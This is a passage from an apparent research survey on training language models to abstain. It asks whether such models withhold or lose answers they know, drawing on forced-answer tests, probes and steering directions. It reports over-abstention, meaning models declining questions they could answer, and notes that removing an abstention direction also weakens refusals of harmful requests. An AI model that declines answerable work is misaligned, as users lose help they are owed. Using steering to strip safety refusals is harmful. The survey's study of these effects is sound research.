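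At equal coverage, the trained models also did no better than a filter that needs little compute. On a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions with a threshold of 60%, one version answered 46.3% of questions with a risk of 32.4%, while the P(True) filter let through 46.5% with a risk of 22.6%. This looks more like R-Tuning's result than TruthRL's, although the method is much closer to TruthRL's.

The small training budget is a plausible cause. Each of Terven and colleagues' runs used 504 questions and 12,096 sampled responses. The settings Zhang and colleagues report for TruthRL imply about 400,000 responses per run on NaturalQuestions or TriviaQA, roughly 33 times as many. If TruthRL's advantage comes from practice at answering, a model with very little practice should show little advantage.

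Other differences would also have held the models back. Terven and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, set the KL penalty 40 times as high (0.04 instead of 0.001), and limited responses to 32 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Their reward required an exact match with a reference answer, so it penalized some correct answers with unexpected wording. The study therefore shows that training a selector can be a good use of a small budget, although the selector had the larger pool of training questions. It is weak evidence of what longer reinforcement learning would achieve.

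The selector did less well on NQ-Open, which has a different kind of question. It scored better than the P(True) filter but still below zero, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher. It still ranked answers better than the original score did, placing a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.8%. But the conversion from scores to probabilities was based on TriviaQA, and it overestimated how likely answers to the harder NQ-Open questions were to be right.

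Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. In a partial review, a person working from ChatGPT's proposed labels judged that 19 NQ-Open responses marked wrong by exact matching were correct. With those corrections, the selector's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training and testing on the same question set each time, both for abstention training and for the probe. Their results therefore don't show which of the two generalizes better to unfamiliar questions.

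### Published abstention models on new material

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests three publicly released models on unfamiliar material, using a benchmark built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The benchmark has 700 questions that older wiki pages can answer and 300 about features that the wiki first described after March 2025. Each model received five passages from the older pages and could also answer from memory.

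Two of the models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained with Trust-Align, a method from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024). The third is the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* (2026), by Zhai, Liang and Kang. All three started from Qwen2.5 models. In the table, partly correct answers count as half correct in the accuracy figures, and figures marked "about" are calculated from the other figures.

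| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | Accuracy on attempted questions | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (starting model) | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% | 35.7% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 89.3% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 44.9% | about 61% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 57.0% |
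| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% | 89.7% |

All three models declined far more of the unanswerable questions and attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues compared them with 40 configurations of general-purpose models and concluded that the training moved them along the existing trade-off rather than beyond it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions, the same share as Abstain-R1, and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. As they point out, this trade-off compares different models and doesn't measure errors among the answers given, so it is not a risk-coverage curve.

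The reported figures allow a closer test of Trust-Align, on the same questions before and after training. The 3B model abstained on 395 answerable questions, and its starting model scored 43.2% on those. The starting model must therefore have scored about 57% on the 305 questions that Trust-Align attempted, where Trust-Align scored 52.2%. The same calculation for the 7B model gives about 65% before training and 57.4% after. Both models' answers got worse on the questions they still attempted, though a mild selection effect hid the decline in the 3B model.

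Trust-Align was also weak at selecting which questions to decline. The 3B starting model scored 43.2% on the declined questions, only 5.9 points below the 49.1% expected if the questions had been declined at random.

Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from the supplied documents, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. That mismatch explains only a small part of the lost coverage. The five passages included the one the question was written from for 91% of the answerable questions, yet the 3B model declined 56% of all answerable questions. It therefore declined at least 47% of them even though it had the source passage. The unfamiliar prompt may also have reduced coverage, since Thakur and colleagues used their own prompt for Trust-Align.

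Abstain-R1 was tested with the prompt template from its training, and much of its abstention came from that template. With the same template, the untrained model already declined 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training raised the first figure by 12 points and lowered the second by less than 3. The template may also account for much of the fall in accuracy from 49.1% to 44.9%, but there is no accuracy figure for the untrained model with the template to confirm this. Filtering alone could explain the rise in attempted-answer accuracy from 50% to about 61%, since it could have achieved up to 67% at this coverage.

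Zhai and colleagues report a better outcome on their own test. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while abstentions on them rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Accuracy on attempted answers rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. Perfectly filtering the starting model's answers would have reached only 61.3% at the same coverage, so some answers must have improved. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not included in the training, accuracy barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.3%.

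The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. Abstain-R1 learned mostly from mathematics problems, without retrieved documents. Its unanswerable questions were ones nobody could answer, such as a problem with an undefined variable. On answerable questions, it received a reward of −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so it had no incentive to abstain merely because it was unsure. The improvement on its own test therefore can't come from a reward for recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

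Practice at answering correctly is the more likely source, and a version that Zhai and colleagues trained without unanswerable questions supports this. It answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and abstained on 0.5%. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gives 10.3 fewer right answers and 9.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions. Filtering that version's answers could match Abstain-R1's results even if slightly more than half of the withheld answers were correct.

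## Forced-answer tests: are known answers withheld or lost

A forced-answer test can help show whether a model trained to abstain is withholding or has lost an answer that it gave correctly before the training. The difference matters to developers because changing the prompt can recover an answer only if it was withheld.

### How the test works

A complete test has four steps:

1. Ask the trained model every question, allow it to abstain, and record which questions it declines.
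2. Ask it the declined questions again with a prompt that forbids abstaining.
3. Ask the starting model the same questions with the same prompt.
4. Compare the two sets of answers question by question.

Suppose the trained model declines 100 four-option questions, and the starting model gets 55 of them right when forced to answer.

| Trained model's forced answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 55 right | It still has most of the answers and was only withholding them. |
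| About 40 right | It has lost some answers, or the prompt fails to bring them out. |
| About 25 right (guessing level) | It has lost nearly all of them, or the prompt fails completely. |

If the starting model had also scored about 25, it would have had nothing to lose, and abstaining would have been the right choice.

Guessing on multiple-choice tests makes losses of knowledge look smaller than they are. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 40 answers and guesses the rest will score about 55, and one that knows only 20 will score about 40. A model that drops from 55 to 40 has lost half of what it knew, although its score fell by only about a quarter. Open-ended questions mostly avoid this problem because blind guesses are almost never right.

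In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the first two steps into a standard protocol and ran it on 16 released models. The first prompt lets the model return "UNANSWERED" when it is unsure. The second pass repeats only the declined questions, with a prompt that demands an answer and gives ten worked examples, all of them answered. Refusing again counts as a wrong answer.

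That last rule causes little error for the models tested, because most of them rarely refused a second time. But a heavily fine-tuned model might keep refusing questions it could answer, and the rule would then count known answers as unknown. Anyone using the protocol to look for lost knowledge would need to count repeated refusals separately.

Pan and colleagues use the two passes to measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. They can't observe either probability in a single run, so they assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance and one for the question's difficulty, and that both follow bell curves. The model declines when the first score passes a cutoff and errs when the second does. Their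 estimate is the correlation that best reproduces the observed counts of right and wrong answers among the declined and the attempted questions.

The model in the earlier example gets 50 of its 63 attempted questions right and, when forced to answer, 10 of the 37 it declined. Its index is about 0.7, where 0 means random abstention and 1 means a perfect ranking. Five real models averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia.

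The index is useful for comparing models with different coverage. When the researchers varied how strongly the first prompt encouraged abstention, the index typically varied by 9% around its mean, compared with 19% for attempted-answer accuracy and 31% for overall accuracy. But it can't detect knowledge loss, because it is calculated without the starting model. A model that loses an answer and then declines the question gets credit for declining.

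### Forced answers from Qwen3

Chen and colleagues ran forced-answer tests on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. Their training prompts came from real conversations between people and chatbots, filtered for requests that call for checkable facts. The reward works as follows:

1. Before training, collect up to ten web pages relevant to each prompt, and drop prompts with fewer than three.
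2. During training, have the model write eight responses to a prompt.
3. For each response, retrieve the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, look for contradictions between the response and the passages. Leaving something out is not an error, and neither is a statement that the passages don't mention.
5. Give a reward of 0 if any part of the response contradicts the passages, and 1 otherwise.

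Under this reward, as explained earlier, only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything.

The short-answer tests were PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The model was prompted in one run to say "I don't know" when uncertain and in the other to give its best guess. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Some of the percentages of right and declined answers were calculated from the published figures.

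| Measure | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Attempted-answer accuracy | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

Filtering alone could explain both rises in attempted-answer accuracy. On PopQA, the starting model gets 20.2% of the questions right when forced to answer, and the trained model attempts 44.8% of them. A filter that kept every correct answer could therefore have reached 45.1% accuracy (20.2/44.8), and the trained model reached 40.2%. On GPQA, the same limit is 66.5%, and the trained model reached 60.9%.

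If training changed no answers, the trained model would have to be good at declining questions that the starting model got wrong. The starting model would have been wrong on 96% of the PopQA questions that the trained model declined, compared with 80% under random abstention. On GPQA, the figures are about 85% and 52%.

Forced-answer accuracy hardly changed after training, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model abstains because it is uncertain, not because it has forgotten. The result supports them less strongly than it first appears, because the model had few right answers to lose. All the published PopQA scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 questions. If so, the starting model gets 101 right when forced to answer, while the trained model gets 103 right when forced and 90 when it may abstain. If training had erased every right answer that the model withholds,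 the forced total would have stayed near 90, so the evidence that those answers survive rests on about 13 questions.

The stopping rule may also have introduced a selection effect, but it was too loose to guarantee the result. Training stopped if any of ten benchmarks, including the two forced-answer tests, fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall on PopQA would have taken the score to about 18.2%, roughly where it would have been if the model had lost all the withheld answers.

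Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were similar. Its wrong answers on PopQA fell from 82.2% to 46.6%, while forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4%. On GPQA, forced-answer accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.6%, a change too small to mean much. Among the 8B versions trained with other methods, forced-answer accuracy on GPQA ranged from 47.5% to 52.2%, and the version trained with a reward for general response quality scored highest.

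Longer answers show the same pattern. In biographies, training reduced the 8B model's average number of factual claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the reduction was in incorrect claims.

### Equal totals can hide lost answers

A model can forget ten answers, learn ten others and finish with the same forced-answer accuracy. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately. On multiple-choice questions, it then subtracts the changes that guessing alone would produce. In its example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the corrected estimate of forgetting is about 6% of the questions instead of 10%. The correction assumes a model that doesn't know the answer picks an option at random, independently each time.

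Guessing could account for many changes on GPQA. A model that knew 31% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 48%, close to Qwen3-8B's result. If it guessed afresh on a second run, about 13% of all questions would change from right to wrong and another 13% from wrong to right, even though the model had neither learned nor forgotten anything. The nearly equal totals of 48.2% and 48.8% could therefore hide substantial forgetting, and even a question-by-question count would need to be corrected for guessing to detect it.

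The GPQA totals suggest that some answers may have changed between runs. If the trained model kept its answers to the questions it attempted when allowed to decline, then it got only 17% of the declined questions right when forced to answer, below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong options on those questions may have been unusually tempting, or the new prompt may have made the model miss questions it had previously answered correctly.

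The clearest question-by-question evidence comes from Che and colleagues' collapsed model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to the point where it abstained on almost every question. When it had to answer questions it had known before training, it still got 94–97% of them right, so it had lost few of those answers. Longer training or other methods may not give the same result.

Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model solved many of its declined puzzles on later attempts, even though it could still abstain. This also suggests that known answers are withheld rather than lost.

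Supervised models should be tested the same way, because some decline far more questions that their starting models could answer. On the Minecraft benchmark, the 3B starting model correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the Trust-Align model declined, or about 170 questions. For the 7B model, Thakur and colleagues report 52.4%, or about 210 questions. Forcing the trained models to answer these questions could show whether the answers are withheld or lost much more clearly than the 13 or so questions on PopQA can.

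### Low accuracy on declined questions

A low forced-answer score can be a sign that a model abstains appropriately. For example, in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one model both to search for documents and to answer from them. The answering role earns a reward only for a correct reply if the documents contain the reference answer, and only for abstaining if they don't. The searching role earns a reward when it finds sufficient documents and the answering role doesn't abstain.

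The forced-answer prompt is the original prompt without the sentence telling the model to reply "unknown" if the documents don't contain the answer. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to attempt and on those it declined but then had to answer.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, attempted | Qwen2.5-7B, declined | Qwen3-8B, attempted | Qwen3-8B, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
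| TriviaQA | 67.8% | 13.8% | 72.0% | 11.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.5% | 17.6% | 59.1% | 20.7% |
| MuSiQue | 26.5% | 4.9% | 27.9% | 4.5% |
| Average of all seven sets | 47.7% | 12.9% | 53.8% | 10.9% |

The models mostly declined questions they could not answer correctly. Qwen3-8B could still correctly answer about one in nine of the questions it declined. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the grader accepted only exact matches with a reference answer.

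How much withholding those answers lowers overall accuracy depends on how often the model abstains. Judging from these figures and the overall scores, Qwen3-8B declines about 8% of TriviaQA questions and 27% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. Forcing it to answer would then add correct answers on about 1% of all TriviaQA questions and nearly 6% of all 2WikiMultihopQA questions.

These results don't show whether the training destroyed knowledge. Testing that would require giving the starting model the questions the trained model declined, with the same documents. If it scored about 11%, like the trained model, then training destroyed little, whereas a score of 30% would suggest serious damage.

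Abstaining during training may also keep a model from learning answers, because it gets less practice at answering. Park and colleagues normally add irrelevant documents to some training examples that already contain the answer, so that the model learns not to abstain just because the evidence is noisy. When they left these examples out, Qwen3-8B abstained too often during training. Its average accuracy was 2.6 points lower even when a new prompt turned abstention off at test time, and 5.3 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA. But the extra examples also teach the model to ignore irrelevant documents, so the loss of that training may explain part of the drop.

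Qwen3-8B recovered some accuracy after about 100 further training steps that rewarded only right answers. Its average rose by 0.7 points, and its NaturalQuestions score rose by 1.8. The extra steps may have undone some of the model's remaining tendency to withhold answers, or may simply have given it more practice.

### How much the prompt matters

Offering an "Unknown" option can make a model withhold answers even without abstention fine-tuning. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of premises. Every problem had a definite answer, and the models got 79.4% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

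The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, so a score of 66% means that the models could have solved about 32% of the problems they had declined. By the same calculation, they knew about 59% of the answers in the full set, so they tended to choose "Unknown" on problems that were harder for them.

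Forced-answer accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and problem sets. GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest, on a set where it had chosen "Unknown" for 69.4% of the problems. Its forced answers there were no better than chance, so most of those abstentions were probably justified.

When Ling and colleagues replaced the "Unknown" option with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often, and some models' responses described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

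These results show why both models in a forced-answer test need the same prompts. If only the trained model's prompt includes an invitation to abstain, the comparison mixes the effects of the invitation and the training. Chen and colleagues avoided this by running the starting model with both prompts. On PopQA, the starting model declined only 8.4% of the questions when invited to abstain, so the invitation alone can't explain the trained model's rate of 55.2%.

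A trained habit of abstaining can also depend entirely on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Their training questions included mathematics problems that were unsolvable because of missing or faulty information. In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B's rate of correctly declining such problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%.

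In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts included the instruction to say "I don't know". Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, meaning the model correctly declined none of them. This is probably because it rarely or never tried abstaining without the instruction during training, so reinforcement learning had few or no abstentions to reward in that half of the prompts. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether suppressed knowledge comes back when the instruction is removed.

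Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction to abstain in the system prompt, the directions a model receives before the user's message. Abstention that depends on an instruction is easy to switch off for a forced-answer test. If a model refuses to answer no matter how it is prompted, researchers can look for the answer in its internal activity.

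## Measurements inside the network

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that later layers use to choose the next word. Researchers have examined these hidden states, and the weights that produce them, for signs that abstaining is a separate behavior that leaves the model's knowledge intact. They have fairly good evidence that training can change how readily a model abstains without erasing its internal signal that a question is unanswerable, but they have not shown that the correct answers a model stops giving after abstention training are still stored in the network.

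Most of this work uses one of three tools. Probes, the simple classifiers used earlier as answer filters, can also predict other things from the hidden state, such as whether a question is answerable. A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from the hidden state to make a behavior more or less likely. In a neuron-level intervention, researchers change the weights of selected neurons (individual units within a layer) and observe how the model's behavior changes.

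### When fine-tuning removes admissions of ignorance

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse of abstention training in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the question set HotpotQA, the model abstained much less often. It might have lost the ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or it might have kept that ability but stopped using it.

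Two tests supported the milder explanation. Further training on "I don't know" examples restored much of the lost honesty within 60 updates, which seems too fast for relearning. Shi and colleagues also fitted probes on the original model to separate answerable questions from false-premise questions from the FalseQA dataset. These probes worked on the fine-tuned model without refitting, so fine-tuning had barely changed the signal they relied on.

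They then tried to bring the honesty back by restoring neurons:

1. Score each neuron by how much it matters for honesty examples compared with task examples, using 128 of each.
2. Keep the top half of the neurons in each layer, and only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most.
3. Reset the weights of these neurons to their values before fine-tuning.
4. Apply a correction, calculated from the honesty examples, so that the restored neurons work with the fine-tuned ones around them.

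This changes about 20% of the model's parameters. The table averages results over five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 is high when a model declines most unanswerable questions and most of the questions it declines are unanswerable. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The averages in the first row are calculated from the published scores.

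| Model | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.65% |
| Retrained on "I don't know" examples | 70.6% | 33.4 points | 27.05% |
| Chosen neurons restored | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.30% |
| Random neurons restored, same correction | 65.4% | 36.3 points | 29.60% |

Restoring the chosen neurons lowered the HotpotQA score by about a third of a point, while retraining lowered it by 3.6 points. A second model, fine-tuned on medical questions, lost no points, but it scored only about 10% to begin with. Restoring random neurons produced nearly half of the improvement in the refusal gap, so part of the improvement comes from the correction step itself, and honesty can also be repaired through neurons other than the chosen ones.

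The gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions is more informative than F1, because a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 67% on a balanced test. On FalseQA, restoring neurons raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3% but narrowed the gap from 23.3 to 17.6 points. If that test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, refusals rose from about 50% to 89% on unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 71% on answerable ones. Restoring neurons mostly made the model refuse more often on this set, and retraining had a similar effect. The recovery within 60 updates is therefore weaker evidence that the model's self-knowledge was intact. On the other four sets, restoring neurons widened the gap.

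An earlier result also suggests that fine-tuning attaches abstention to a signal the model already has. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained to refuse, that track whether the model recognizes the person or thing in a question. Removing the "unknown" direction from the chat version sharply reduced its refusals for lack of knowledge.

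None of this shows that a model retains facts after abstention training. A model can recognize an unfamiliar name or a false premise without having the answer to any particular question, and it could keep that ability while losing answers it had before.

### Turning abstention up and down

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, built a steering direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: reading passages that lack the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. For each kind, they subtracted the average hidden state on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones. They then extracted the main component that the three differences share and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at one layer:

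new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model toward abstaining, and a negative α away from it. The table shows how often the three main models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B) abstained. The random direction is a control applied at the same strength.

| Questions | Push | Before | Abstention direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, of the three kinds above | Toward abstaining | 0% | 78–100% | 1–12% |
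| TriviaQA, not used to build the direction | Toward abstaining | 0% | 88–93% | 1–13% |
| Unanswerable, of the three kinds above | Away from abstaining | 100% | 2–41% | 56–84% |
| Conversational openers | Toward abstaining | 8–14% | 64–90% | 4–10% |

The starting rates are 0% and 100% because Lim and colleagues kept only answerable questions that each model had attempted and unanswerable ones that it had declined. The direction controls abstention, but it doesn't distinguish questions the model should decline from questions it should answer. When pushed toward abstaining, for example, Llama replied to a casual greeting by pointing out that there was no earlier conversation.

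Some of the responses that steering induced and the judge counted as abstentions were false. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered models denied that any such person existed, although the answer is Cleopatra. The judge counted any rejection of a question's premise as abstention, even when the response also gave an answer. In Qwen3.5, 60% of responses on the first three question sets both abstained and gave an answer, and only 28% abstained without giving one.

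In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made their directions from more closely matched questions, changing one phrase in each, for example replacing a real novel with an invented one. They calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, subtracting a direction reduced abstention in all three groups. Adding one increased abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things, but also made the model decline more of the answerable questions in every group. Directions from unmatched questions had weaker effects, probably because they also captured differences in topic and style.

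Steering can reduce accuracy when it makes abstention more common on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested a steering direction on a bias benchmark in which only some questions include enough context to answer. Steering changed the response to "unknown" on 23.1% of the questions without enough context and 20.8% of those with it. In the religion category, accuracy on questions with enough context fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

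Gentler steering can avoid such damage. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer questions about images. Refusals of questions that the image couldn't answer rose by 1 to 15 percentage points. The models still described images whenever asked, and their scores on MMMU, a broad test of reasoning with images, changed by less than half a point. However, caution increased much less than in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

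### Are the released answers correct?

Subtracting an abstention direction could reveal suppressed knowledge, but only if someone checks the resulting answers. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Itai and colleagues graded them. In both studies, the questions used for steering also had no correct answers, because the premise was false, the information was missing or the subject was invented. When Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played an invented character in a real film, the unsteered model's response expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted a refusal direction, the model fabricated an answer, naming an actress and describing in its reasoning how it had checked the name.

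Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, graded Qwen3-1.7B's responses to 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. Pushing its hidden state along a direction away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that this direction controls how the response opens, not the knowledge behind it.

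Another of Kazei's experiments supports that interpretation. Steering the model toward refusal made it open with refusal wording every time, but only about a third of those responses ended up as refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without steering led to refusals equally often, so steering seems to work mostly by changing the first few words.

This separates the refusal from the answer, but it doesn't test whether abstention training hides correct answers. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the data could hardly have contained the answers. Steering would likely produce wrong answers to these questions even if it released everything the model had learned.

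Sadeghi and Becker (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026) steered the model the other way, toward "unknown", and examined which errors disappeared. For each of 4,000 PopQA questions, the model gave its most probable answer and five sampled ones. An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers was right and at most two samples repeated the most probable answer, and as confident if at least four did. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. It rarely corrected an error, even when one of the sampled answers was right.

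The "unknown" direction therefore mainly filters out answers the model gives inconsistently. It does little about false answers the model repeats every time, which may also be the hardest for abstention training to remove. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model remembers about a subject from those that don't. The first kind looks much like correct recall inside the network, and after refusal training the model declined only 33% of the test questions that produced this kind.

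None of these steering studies tested for suppression. That would require taking questions that a starting model answers correctly but its abstention-trained version declines, subtracting the abstention direction, and grading the resulting answers. The closest evidence is still the forced-answer test on Che and colleagues' collapsed model, which kept nearly all of its known answers.

Researchers could also use probes to study this question. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on base models could still read information in the instruction-tuned versions that safety training makes them withhold, so the training had not erased it. A comparable test for abstention would look for the withheld answer itself, rather than a general sign of whether the model knows it.

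### What a probe can and cannot show

If a probe can predict whether an answer will be right, the hidden state contains information related to correctness. That is enough to filter answers using the probe, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses this information in abstaining.

The information a probe finds may be about the question rather than the model. In Kazei's question set, nearly every question about recent events names a year, so a classifier that reads only the question could predict many refusals. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and subject area. When predicting which questions Qwen3-1.7B would refuse and which it would answer wrongly, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.3 points. But when predicting whether Qwen's answers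 would be correct, the probe's advantage was 3 points or less, which is within the noise.

Shi and colleagues' main comparison has no such control. A question's wording often reveals a false premise, so their transferred probes could be detecting that wording more than the model's awareness of its own limits.

Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger correctness signal. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points, and it kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when Kazei moved it between question sets. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it confidently got wrong, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Abstention training may therefore strengthen the internal signal, but this is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers just three models that also differ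 in many other ways.

Even a signal that belongs to the model may have little influence on its behavior. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference between group averages than the best detectors were. A good detector adjusts for variation within each group, and can therefore rely on features that accompany the concept. Changing those features may not change what the model writes. The two kinds of direction were less clearly separated for "unknown".

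Similarly, as Suresh and colleagues point out, controlling refusal by steering along a direction doesn't establish that the unmodified model uses that direction to decide whether a question is answerable.

### The link with safety refusals

Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance share some of the same mechanisms inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt was about something invented or unverifiable, another made a sensitive request, and the other two were close variants that the model should answer.

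The direction for each type of refusal is the difference between the hidden states on prompts that call for that refusal and those on their answerable variants. Where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Three of the six models had received extra training in both kinds of refusal, and their similarities were only 0.01 to 0.05 lower than those of the models they started from. The extra training seems to have worked largely through mechanisms the models already had.

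A probe trained to spot safety refusals also classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Differences between the two types of refusal became pronounced in the last layers, where the knowledge direction was associated with words about availability and the safety direction with words about law and privacy. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, although the size of the effect varied widely between models. Adding only the part of a direction specific to one type changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues only added directions, so their steering experiments didn't test whether removing one kind of refusal also removes the other.

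The overlap between the two refusals depends on how researchers measure it. Itai and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.19 between their most effective knowledge and safety directions, while Lim and colleagues found 0.25 to 0.68 between their general abstention direction and a safety one. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Itai and colleagues compared ordinary trivia questions with harmful instructions. Son and colleagues matched the topics closely, so many of their knowledge prompts resemble sensitive requests, such as one for an invented person's phone number, which a model might decline partly for privacy reasons.

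Changing how often a model abstains can also affect its safety refusals, even though the two directions are only weakly similar. When Lim and colleagues subtracted their abstention direction, built entirely from harmless questions, all the models they tested also became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Removing the part of the direction that overlapped with the safety direction weakened this side effect in two of the three main models but hardly changed it in Llama. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions barely affected safety refusals, but subtracting the one for missing knowledge reduced them. A developer who uses steering to recover withheld answers would therefore need to retest the model's safety.

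## Benchmark tests of general capabilities

Abstention training can make a model withhold answers it knows. It can also lower performance on tasks that have little to do with gaps in knowledge, either because the model starts declining problems it can solve or because it attempts them and does worse. Most benchmarks give no points for either a declined problem or a wrong answer, so a reader needs the abstention rate to tell the two apart.

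Some methods of training models for honesty have left most benchmark scores almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues' claim that supervised and reinforcement-learning methods for honesty "inevitably" cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier abilities, is therefore too strong. The R-Tuning baseline in the TruthRL experiments does come close to fitting it, since it declined to answer most of the school mathematics problems that its starting model could solve.

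### Open-ended chat

*Alignment for Honesty* contains the earliest test of this kind. Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA2-Chat-13B general requests, such as summarizing a text or writing a story, before and after abstention training. GPT-4 and a specialized grading model, AUTO-J, rated the responses from 1 to 10. GPT-4's average rating was 8.62 for the model before training, 8.61 for the version that states its confidence in words, and 8.56 for the version trained on ten examples per question. AUTO-J's average ratings, in the same order, were 5.56, 5.54 and 5.52.

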